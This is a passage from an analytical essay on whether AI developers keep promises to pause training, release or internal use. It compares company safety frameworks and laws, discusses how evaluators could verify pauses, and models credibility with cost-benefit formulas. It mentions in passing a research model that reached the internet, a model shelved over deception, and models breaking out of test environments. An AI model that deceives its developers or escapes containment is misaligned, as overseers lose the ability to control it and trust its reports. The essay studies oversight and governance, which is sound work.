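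The objection about independence is the most serious for checking a pause, because the public can't see the evidence and would have to take METR's word for it. Using several evaluators with different funders and social circles would help. Staffing matters less for a narrow question about one training run, and METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Lack of authority would be a decisive weakness if METR's job were to stop Anthropic from training, but an evaluator needs only access and the right to publish to report whether training stopped. Anthropic could withdraw both, though it would be hard to do so unnoticed during a pause.

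The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors backed by the government would be enough to enforce rules within the US, because a company is unlikely to physically tamper with its own data centres. For an agreement between governments, it would want stronger checks on the hardware, such as devices that monitor network traffic.

The table assumes that the developer has promised only one kind of pause.

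| Kind of pause | What an honest developer would show | Who could check it | Breach most likely to go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | The model's name, the date its training ended and its test results | Anyone, for an open launch; assessors who can run the model, for the claim that it is finished | Selling a smaller model trained on the withheld model's output |
| Training pause | Matching fingerprints of the weights over time, and logs that cover every chip | Embedded evaluators, with help from chip suppliers, power records and staff | Training a copy on rented chips or on chips reported as idle |
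| Scaling pause | All the compute that went into each model, including earlier runs, and capability test results | Auditors with access to logs and chip records | Several runs in a row on the same weights, each below the limit |
| Internal-use limit | Records of every session with the model and the purpose of the work | Only evaluators who can read those sessions | Capability research recorded as safety research or customer work |

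## What companies have promised and what the law requires

An embedded evaluator can report whether a company stopped training, but finding out whether it had to stop requires checking its written policies and the law. Developers have published and revised these policies, called safety frameworks, since 2023. Depending on a framework's wording, a dangerous test result can delay a launch, a training run, both or neither.

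### Twelve frameworks side by side

In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared, and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon, xAI and the South Korean company Naver had conditions only for halting deployment, and NVIDIA and the coding start-up Magic had conditions only for halting development. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, had neither.

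Some of the promises are much firmer than others. Microsoft would "pause development and deployment" if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce, and would resume only when its methods could do so. Amazon would not deploy a model that passed the company's danger threshold without adequate safeguards. Magic would stop developing its models if they scored above 50% on a public programming test before it had built proper tests for dangerous abilities, and would wait until those tests were ready. NVIDIA mentioned "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but did not say when that would be.

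xAI gave numbers, but only for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. An outsider who could run the tests could check these conditions exactly, but a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass.

Nearly all the frameworks leave the company to judge whether its own safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.

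Several frameworks call for a release pause at a lower level of danger than a training pause. The version of Meta's framework that METR compared had a "high" threshold for models that significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack without making it possible, and a "critical" threshold for models that do make it possible. Meta would not release a high-risk model, and would stop developing a critical one if it could not reduce the risk. G42 would instead restrict deployment if its protections against misuse fell short, and pause further development if its protections against theft fell short.

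If Northgate adopted Meta's two thresholds and rated Heron "high", it would have to keep Heron from customers but could finish the training run and let its 2,000 programmers use the model. Restricting release before training or internal use made sense when the main danger was outsiders misusing a chatbot, but it works less well for a model that helps build its successor or breaks out of its test environment.

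At the critical level, Meta made the firmer promise to pause development while it investigated whether other obstacles still stood between the model and a catastrophe. If it found some, it would add new scenarios to the framework and rate the model again, perhaps lower. That may be right when the first rating was wrong, but it lets the company end its pause by revising the definition that triggered it.

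Google DeepMind's text, also as of December 2025, contained no outright promise to halt training. It gave examples of when the company would consider further development or deployment acceptable. One was security matching that of other models with similar capabilities. If that includes competitors' models, weak security across the industry would lower the standard. The company was stricter about internal use. Once a model reached the threshold for speeding up machine-learning research, Google DeepMind would require an approved safety case before large-scale internal deployment as well as before release.

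### Anthropic's pledge, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind, in September 2023. It promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. It also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training, or a long delay between training and release. The second promise is unusual because it commits a company to prepare for the cost of a pause in advance. That promise would be much harder to keep today because Anthropic owes about $1.3 billion a week in contractual payments, although customers' demand for chips would cover part of that.

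Later versions made the training promise more specific. Under version 2.2, in force until February 2026, Anthropic had to protect sufficiently dangerous models with a set of safeguards called ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. If it couldn't do so immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those also failed to protect a model against misuse, Anthropic had to withdraw it from customers and substitute a less capable one. If the model was poorly protected against theft, Anthropic had to delete the weights and pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

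Anthropic also loosened some requirements as they came due. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing the latest round three days late. It argued that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it widened the list of insiders whom its ASL-3 security did not have to stop. Both changes were small and publicly announced, but they set a pattern in which Anthropic was more likely to change a difficult requirement than to stop a model because of it.

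The much larger change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the strictest measures into the second group. For an AI that can automate research, for example, its recommendations to the industry include controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't get around. Its own plans for such an AI include ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical AI development work and an outside review of its risk reports. Version 3.0 also dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards lag and the promise about finances.

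In an appendix, Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay both development and deployment in two situations. Both concern only "highly capable" models, meaning those that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
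- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor merely adopts one better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

These conditions probably don't cover Anthropic's situation. Suppose Northgate has two rivals a few months behind, one careful and one careless. Northgate has no clear lead, and its rivals don't all have strong safeguards, so a framework copied from version 3.0 would not require a delay. Amodei has described the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that neither condition holds now. The capability threshold may be close, since METR found that AI help was making Anthropic's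 models improve nearly twice as fast, though it did not use the 2018 to 2024 pace as its baseline.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the new version. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For instance, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous. A long laboratory study was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped in 2023. Third, one company might be unable to implement the safeguards for higher levels. The research organisation RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

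These rested on the argument that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It rejected the option of defining its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, because that would have gone against the policy's purpose.

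That last point counts in Anthropic's favour. Openly abandoning a promise misleads the public less than keeping it on paper with an empty definition. The argument about competition is weaker, because any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can make it. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all make it, none of them pauses, and each can give the other two as its reason.

Häggström's criticism of Anthropic's waiting periods, that the company should slow down whatever its competitors do, also applies here. The two sides disagree about how rivals would respond if one company stopped. If rivals continue at the same speed, a lone pause removes one dangerous developer from the race, along with its safety research. If rivals have been copying the company that stops, they slow down too, and the pause achieves more than Anthropic assumes. The two sides also disagree about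 how much good a frontier company's safety research does, which is harder to measure than the speed of its rivals.

Anthropic's own conduct complicates its case. In November it delayed pretraining its next model, although no incident forced it to, and did not wait for its competitors to do the same. A company can evidently slow down alone, at least for six weeks, but it may be more willing to do so by choice than to commit to it in advance.

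Anthropic has since revised the policy again, and version 3.1, from April, makes explicit that the company may pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it (Anthropic, 2026). This clarification adds no constraint, since every company already has that freedom. The same version specifies that the threshold for AI research is a doubling of the overall rate at which AI capabilities advance, not of researchers' productivity. A productivity threshold would have been lower, because doubling research labour less than doubles progress. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling research labour yields about 1.5 times as much software progress with the same compute.

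Version 3.2, also from April, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The Trust must also approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, focused on the threat of new biological and chemical weapons. None of these revisions restored the 2023 pledge.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise of disclosure, which, unlike a release rule, also covers models used only inside the company. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Once it decides that an internal model qualifies, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model changes the risks. Anthropic must also explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. If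 it relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must approve the report as well as the chief executive. But it can meet all these duties while continuing to train and use the model.

### OpenAI's two levels and the rewrite

OpenAI's framework also covered both training and release from the start. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises the December 2023 version in its entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* as limiting deployment or development according to a model's risk level.

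The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI deploys it, but during development it needs only appropriate security controls. A Critical model must have safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard, it is to "halt further development". This is the document's firmest promise of a training pause, and it applies only at the Critical level, which no OpenAI model had officially reached before Astra.

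*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anyone can see such a release. Anthropic's remaining promise also allows for careless competitors, but it depends on how capable their unreleased models are and how well they have protected them, which Anthropic would often have to guess.

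The worst incident of 2026, the Hugging Face breach, exposed a gap in the framework. The framework covered every frontier model that OpenAI planned to release, and AI agents for internal use if they substantially advanced the frontier. For other models in development, OpenAI would choose a checkpoint to assess if its own forecasts suggested a severe risk. The research model in the breach was not bound for release, so much depended on OpenAI's estimate of its abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was not monitoring the model because, by Pachocki's account, it had underestimated what the model could do.

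In its August statement, OpenAI promised to revise the framework to connect safeguards across training and deployment. On 28 September, three days after the company disclosed its second big halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The 2025 framework restricts training once a model reaches a stated level of danger. The September guidelines would require a check before every frontier RL run, whatever the model's rating, so they would not depend on estimating its abilities correctly.

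OpenAI's guidelines cover RL but not pretraining. The company called them early guidelines, described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, groups the company's safeguards by stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. For internal deployment it tests their alignment and closely monitors their behaviour, and for external deployment it protects against misuse and misalignment at scale. Internal use now has its own stage between research and release, which it lacked in the two levels of the 2025 framework. But a list of safeguards for each stage is weaker than a commitment to halt if one fails. The clause about Critical models still appears to be the clearest halting rule OpenAI has published.

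OpenAI has also made promises outside the framework, and these are easier to weaken. On 12 September Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the arrangement as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the earlier, stronger pledge. Because no document set out the access Altman had promised, OpenAI could judge itself by the weaker commitments.

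### Duties in law, stage by stage

California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Most of the specific deadlines in these laws fall at release, though each law also includes provisions that apply before release.

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework. According to the text that METR reproduces, the framework must describe how they review their safeguards when they decide to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". They must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and publish a report on each new model no later than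 its release.

SB 53 therefore covers models that a company does not sell to outsiders. It requires descriptions, assessments and reports, but sets no level of danger at which a company must stop training. A developer could comply by publishing a framework with weak conditions and following it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which amounts to a compulsory release pause. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. It now mainly requires developers to publish a framework, report on new models and give notice of serious incidents within 72 hours.

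The EU's rules apply earliest in a model's development. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ operations in training, so the duty can arise during training or before it starts. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from development. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it commit to continue with the "development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They must also carry out a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market and lighter checks at chosen points during development. Meta declined to sign the code.

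The code contains all four kinds of pause, but it is doubtful how far it applies inside a company, because the EU's law covers models that a provider places on the European market and largely exempts research before that point. Anthropic's Model 2, which the company never planned to release, might fall outside the law altogether, but a model being prepared for European customers does not.

| Law | During training | Internal use | Release | Power to stop a model |
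|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Framework must set thresholds and safeguards | Framework must cover extensive use; regular risk summaries to the state | Report on the model by launch | None; fines up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Report on the model by launch | None; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
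| EU rules for general-purpose models | Notice to the Commission; signatories continue only if risk is acceptable | Covered by the code, but doubtful for models never sold in the EU | Full risk assessment beforehand | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the market |

American fines are tiny compared with the money at stake. In the Heron example, a six-week delay in release costs Northgate $1.3 billion, or about $1.3 million an hour. California's largest fine for one violation is less than an hour of sales. The EU can fine a provider 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year. For Anthropic, that would be about $135 million on its 2025 revenue, but around $2 billion after a full year at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The larger figure is comparable to the $1.6 billion cost of halting Heron for six weeks.

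A company's legal framework and its best-known promises can also be separate documents. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI divided its commitments in a similar way in May 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), its new *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the new document uses the legal compute thresholds.

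It is reasonable for a company to keep its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance framework, since it may want to promise more than the law demands without risking a fine for every shortfall. But a promise to halt training may then have legal force only if the company puts it in the compliance framework. SB 53 requires a company to publish any material change to that framework, with a justification, within 30 days. A company can drop a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy without publishing the change or a justification, though SB 53 still forbids materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

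### A government that could refuse

None of these laws would have let an official order Anthropic to stop using Mythos Preview in March, or OpenAI to stop the run that reached the internet in September. US officials did intervene in 2026. They pressed OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, and export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both interventions concerned who outside the company could use a model.

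In his November essay, Amodei proposed extending that power to the training and internal use of models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities. He also proposed making his industry-wide waiting period a legal requirement.

This fits with the reasoning behind version 3.0, in which Anthropic wrote that the best way to carry out its recommendations was probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. A rule binding every frontier company would remove Anthropic's main reason for not binding itself. Officials would still face the difficulty that made Anthropic's own thresholds ambiguous, and they would know less about the models than the company does, but they would not lose sales by rejecting a developer's argument.

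Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the waiting period but would tie it to release, much as Lifland suggests for models that can do most AI research. No company could use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to it for at least 90 days. He thinks this would be very valuable for improving alignment step by step. If regulators had applied the rule to Mythos Preview and counted Fable 5, released on 9 June, as its public version, Anthropic's researchers could not have used the model for capability research until 7 September. Under a 90-day wait alone, they could have started on 25 May.

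Patel's rule would automatically turn a release pause into a limit on internal use. If OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, it could never use that model to develop the next one, which seems right for a model it shelved over deception. The rule would be harsher for a model that behaved well but had too much knowledge of viruses, because the developer would have to either sell it or give up its help with research, and competition would push towards selling. A regulator would also have to decide whether a limited release counts under the rule. If it does, a company could comply by releasing a model to a few chosen partners, without real public scrutiny. If it doesn't, Anthropic would have lost months of its own research while Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start.

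## Which pause promises developers are likelier to keep

No law yet lets an official halt a training run or bar a company from using its own model, so most pauses will last only as long as the developer keeps its word. Whether it does depends on its incentives when the pause falls due, and by then it often has less to gain from the pause than when it made the promise.

### How a sensible promise becomes unattractive

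*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes this problem for governments. Suppose a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. People expect the government to protect any houses that are built, so they build them, and the government then builds the dams. The government has learned nothing new in the meantime, but its announcement can no longer influence people who have already built.

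Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is the best choice at each moment, given what has already happened. They show that such a policy can turn out worse than a fixed rule. The full effect of a later policy has two parts:

full effect = effect on what happens afterwards + effect, through expectations, on what people did beforehand

When the time comes to act, the policymaker can no longer change what people did beforehand, so it ignores the second part.

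A promise to pause also benefits a developer before it has to be kept. Engineers take jobs because of it, customers sign contracts, rivals copy it, and politicians may feel less need for a law. Anthropic hoped its 2023 policy would encourage others to adopt something similar, and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* comes from an engineer who had recommended the company by name while counting on its pledge to pause. By the time a model crosses the danger threshold, the developer has already had most of these benefits and is left mainly with the cost of pausing.

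The cost of keeping a promise also grows as the work proceeds. Releasing Heron was worth $4.7 billion to Northgate before the experiments and $9.7 billion at the end of the run. A promise never to release a dangerous Heron would therefore cost about twice as much to keep at the end of the run as when Northgate made it.

Once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it, but governments keep their promise to enforce patents because they want people to keep inventing. A developer that expects to make more promises has a similar reason to keep its current one. That reason weakens if the developer thinks the race is nearly over. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post expected Amodei to keep his word on safety unless superintelligence was less than a few months away, because breaking it now would lose trust for very little gain. If that is right, developers are least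 likely to keep a promise to pause just before superintelligence, when a pause would matter most.

### How a developer can show that it means it

Because a careless company can publish the same promise as a careful one, outsiders learn more when a developer accepts a loss that a careless company would refuse. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that people can make their threats and promises believable by giving up their freedom to back out. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished this method, which he called tying hands, from sinking costs. A leader who ties his hands will suffer later if he backs down, for example because voters will punish him. Sinking costs means bearing them at the start, for example by mobilising troops.

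Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added installment costs, which the sender bears over time whatever happens, and reducible costs, which it bears at the start but can recover by doing what it said it would. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four mechanisms to AI. The table gives one of the paper's examples of each mechanism and a possible equivalent for a pause.

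| Signal | When the developer pays | Example for AI | Equivalent for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | Public commitment to test models | Publishing a dated promise to stop training |
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever happens | Building test facilities | Buying a monitoring system before any model needs it |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems | Hiring outside evaluators for five years |
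| Reducible cost | At the start, but it can recover the money | Investing in models that are easier to interpret | Paying a deposit that it gets back after the pause |

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, and on average they do better by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands makes war more likely. Tying hands has a similar attraction for a developer, who gives up nothing by publishing a promise if no dangerous model appears. But the promise ties the developer's hands only if somebody will punish a breach, and Fearon acknowledged that real cases don't always follow his model's logic about bluffing.

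Quek tested how each kind of cost affected whether observers believed a signal. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a signal more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. These experiments measured what observers believed, not whether the sender would follow through. Quek also points out that a sender can often stop paying installments, so an installment signal may itself need a promise to back it up.

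A sunk cost in this sense is almost the opposite of sunk compute. If Northgate spends $300 million on monitoring it doesn't yet need, a careless rival probably wouldn't match it, so the spending is some evidence that Northgate cares about safety. The $600 million it has put into Heron by week 12 is also gone, but any company that wanted to sell Heron would have spent it. The monitoring money doesn't change what a pause would cost later, whereas the Heron money leaves Northgate with a model that is cheap to finish and therefore harder to scrap.

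*Decoding Intentions* also covers an early release pause, in which Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released something similar. The paper counted this as an installment cost that showed Anthropic was willing to avoid a rush. The delay cost Anthropic sales, but it was a poor guide to what the company would do once it had powerful models and huge bills, because a small company in 2023 had much less to lose by waiting.

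### A condition for keeping a promise

Suppose a developer weighs only costs and benefits. It will keep a promise to pause if:

S + p × F > C

Here S is the safety benefit of the pause as the developer values it, p is the chance that outsiders detect a breach, F is the penalty if they do, and C is the cost of pausing. S is usually smaller than the benefit to the world. If a pause would prevent an accident costing Northgate $1 billion and other people $50 billion, Northgate may count little more than its own $1 billion.

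The table applies the condition to four promises by Northgate, each lasting six weeks. The costs come from the Heron example. The scaling pause interrupts Heron partway through training, and Northgate is assumed to recover $0.2 billion by training smaller models instead. The internal-use limit is a waiting period before researchers can use Heron. The penalty is $2 billion in every case, mostly in lost customers and staff, and equals five weeks of Heron's revenue. The safety benefits and chances of detection are guesses, chosen to fit how hard each pause is to check. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

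| Promise | Cost (C) | Safety benefit (S) | Chance of detection (p) | S + p × F | Result | Penalty needed to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | 1.3 | 0.2 | 95% | 2.1 | Kept | 1.2 |
| Internal-use limit | 0.3 | 0.1 | 15% | 0.4 | Just kept | 1.3 |
| Scaling pause | 1.4 | 0.3 | 50% | 1.3 | Just broken | 2.2 |
| Training pause | 1.6 | 0.3 | 40% | 1.1 | Broken | 3.3 |

Whether Northgate keeps the release pause and the training pause depends on the chance of being caught. It would break the release pause if that chance fell below 55%, but it can hardly launch a product in secret. It would keep the training pause if the chance rose above 65%, which embedded evaluators with full logs might achieve. The result for the scaling pause is so close that a small change in any input would reverse it.

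Northgate would keep the internal-use limit even though it could probably break it without being caught, because the wait costs too little to justify the risk. If Heron doubled researchers' productivity instead of raising it by 20%, the wait would cost $1.5 billion, and Northgate would keep the limit only if it feared a penalty of more than $9 billion for getting caught. The training pause would then cost $2.8 billion and the scaling pause about $2.6 billion, because both also delay Heron's help to researchers. The release pause would still cost $1.3 billion, and as models get better at research, it may be the only one of the four that Northgate would keep.

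Northgate would break all four promises in the table if the penalty were $1 billion, and keep all four if it were about $3.3 billion. American fines are far too small to make a difference, so the result depends on how strongly customers, staff and officials would react, and nobody has good evidence on that.

A developer that thinks its rivals are more dangerous than it is may expect a pause to reduce safety. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, gives an example of two countries that could each build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Stopping therefore raises the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival is racing, while racing raises it by 40 points if the rival is going slowly.

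Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. A developer in a stag hunt may break a promise to pause if it would be pausing alone, but keep it if it is confident that its rivals are pausing too. Carlsmith adds that some players may not believe in the risk at all and would race whatever the others did.

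### Are release pauses really more credible?

Under these assumptions, a promise to withhold a model is much more credible than a promise to stop training one. The argument rests on cost, visibility and the rules developers work under, and each part has a weakness.

A release pause costs less than a training pause because the company can keep using the model. In the Heron example, it saves only $0.3 billion of the $1.6 billion that a training pause would cost, since both delay sales by six weeks. The saving is large only when the model is very useful for research. If Heron does double productivity, the release pause is cheap because it does not stop the most dangerous use of the model.

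Northgate would gain only slightly more money by selling a finished model than by breaking a pause at week 12. But a finished model is more tempting to sell, because it can bring in revenue the next week and the managers who want to sell it no longer have to argue that it will work. If the safety benefit grows in proportion to the length of the pause, Northgate would keep a release pause of up to about 11 weeks. It would break a six-month pause, which would cost about $4.4 billion in lost sales, against roughly $2.8 billion in safety benefit and expected penalty.

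Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example also gives a reason to act earlier, by pausing training rather than deployment. In the example, a law against building houses on the plain would solve the problem, whereas a promise not to build dams would not. Training a model that the company may not sell is rather like building the house. But the government enforces its law on other people, while a developer that promises not to train has to enforce the promise on itself. The example therefore supports legal limits on training more than it supports trusting a company's own promise to stop.

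The best argument for the ranking is that a company can't sell a model to the public without the public noticing. But people who see a release can't always tell whether it breaks a promise. If Northgate has promised to withhold Heron "until our safeguards are good enough", it can release the model the next day and say that they now are. In 2019, according to Tech Trenches, OpenAI considered the full GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, then released it in stages over the rest of the year. OpenAI had set no test for when the danger would be over, so it is hard to say whether it kept its word.

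Limited release can further weaken a promise not to deploy. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to selected partners, which didn't break any promise. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group reached the model on the day of the announcement through a contractor's access. A company under pressure for revenue could keep adding partners and still truthfully say it had not released the model to the public.

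Finally, more rules apply at release than during development. The gap is small in companies' own frameworks, which set conditions for halting development almost as often as for halting deployment, but it is wider in law and government practice. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit their models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it. A developer that launches without such a test risks annoying officials who can cause it problems, which raises the penalty for breaking a release promise.

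Keeping a release promise is weak evidence that a developer is careful, because a careless one will also delay a release when officials ask it to or when the delay does little harm to its business. Suppose an outsider thinks Northgate is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careful company keeps a release promise 95% of the time and a careless one 80%. Seeing Northgate keep the promise would raise the chance that it is careful from 50% to only 54%. For a training promise the figures might be 60% and 10%, and seeing Northgate keep it would raise the chance to 86%. Release promises are easier to believe in advance, but a developer that keeps one has given little reason to believe its promises that are harder to keep.

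### What Anthropic's change of policy shows

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to The Next Web. A Tech Trenches writer notes that the company was valued at about $4 billion when it made the pledge, $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion when it dropped the pledge. The writer concludes that companies drop a commitment once it becomes a disadvantage, but admits that the dates can't prove motive. Anthropic's valuation rose almost continuously in this period, so nearly any change it made would have followed a rise.

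Anthropic changed the text of its promise before it had publicly declared that the condition for a pause was met. The inequality S + p × F > C assumes that a developer must either keep a promise or break it, but a developer can also rewrite it. If the penalty for rewriting is lower than the penalty for a breach, the developer will rewrite, so the strength of the promise depends on the lower penalty.

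The old pledge also had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. The clause in the first version applied only in an extreme emergency, and Anthropic broadened it in the second. Many readers still took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause.

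They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a higher danger level, because doing so would have brought very costly safeguards or a pause. A strict promise can therefore make a developer less honest in its own measurements. Outsiders who rely on those measurements would be less likely to notice that a pause was due. This is a good reason to have someone else decide when the condition is met.

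Anthropic's old pledge covered both development and deployment, and the company dropped both parts, so this episode doesn't show that training promises are weaker than release promises. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place, which required little extra from it and didn't depend on what competitors did. It seems to have dropped the commitments that could put it behind its rivals.

That same month, Anthropic kept a restriction on military use of Claude despite being penalized for it. Days after the change, according to The Next Web, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk because it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier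 Essay*, is more mixed, judging that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choices in ways that are not obvious.

### Pausing without a promise

In November Anthropic delayed pretraining although it no longer had a pledge that could require a delay. This is evidence that Anthropic is sometimes willing to pause, but not that it keeps promises to pause, because it had made none that applied. Most of the other 2026 cases have the same limitation.

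| Case | Did a published promise require it? | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, August | Probably | Recent security breach, pressure from staff |
| OpenAI's halts in July and September | Apparently not | Holes in test systems that engineers had to fix |
| Anthropic's RL pause, August | No | Faulty practice tasks, security repairs |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | No | Normal gap between runs, chips needed elsewhere |
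| Mythos Preview withheld, April | No | Fear of blame for attacks, too few chips to serve it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | Unclear | A product that customers would have found unreliable |

Only OpenAI's restrictions on Astra look like a developer keeping a promise, and OpenAI was rewriting that promise at the time. Mythos is a clear example of a developer holding back a model without having promised to. Anthropic withheld it because of its hacking ability, but Williams and Freund note that the company's policy in force from February no longer mentioned cyber operations.

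The main alternative explanation for the pauses between July and September is that incidents forced them, since part of each pause went to repairs that a careless company would also have had to make. OpenAI did more than the repairs required when it abandoned the run that had reached the internet, so that decision is better evidence that it was willing to accept a loss.

A chip shortage could also explain some of the restraint. Anthropic was short of chips for part of the year, and both withholding Mythos Preview and delaying pretraining left more chips for paying customers. Nothing published shows that this was the reason for either pause. Even so, the shortage probably made both pauses less expensive for Anthropic than they would have been for a company with spare chips, so they are weaker signals than they first appear.

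Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the November delay. The announcement came 11 days after a stock-market debut that had raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). One day's share price can move for many reasons, and rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption were also circulating. But if investors reward a company for announcing a delay, a careless company might announce one too.

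Anthropic's staff moves are harder to fake. Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference, to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Those people could have been improving the next model. This is an installment cost, which Anthropic can end by moving them back, as it did with most of the product teams it had moved in the spring. Outsiders could learn more from where these employees work in a year than from the announcement.

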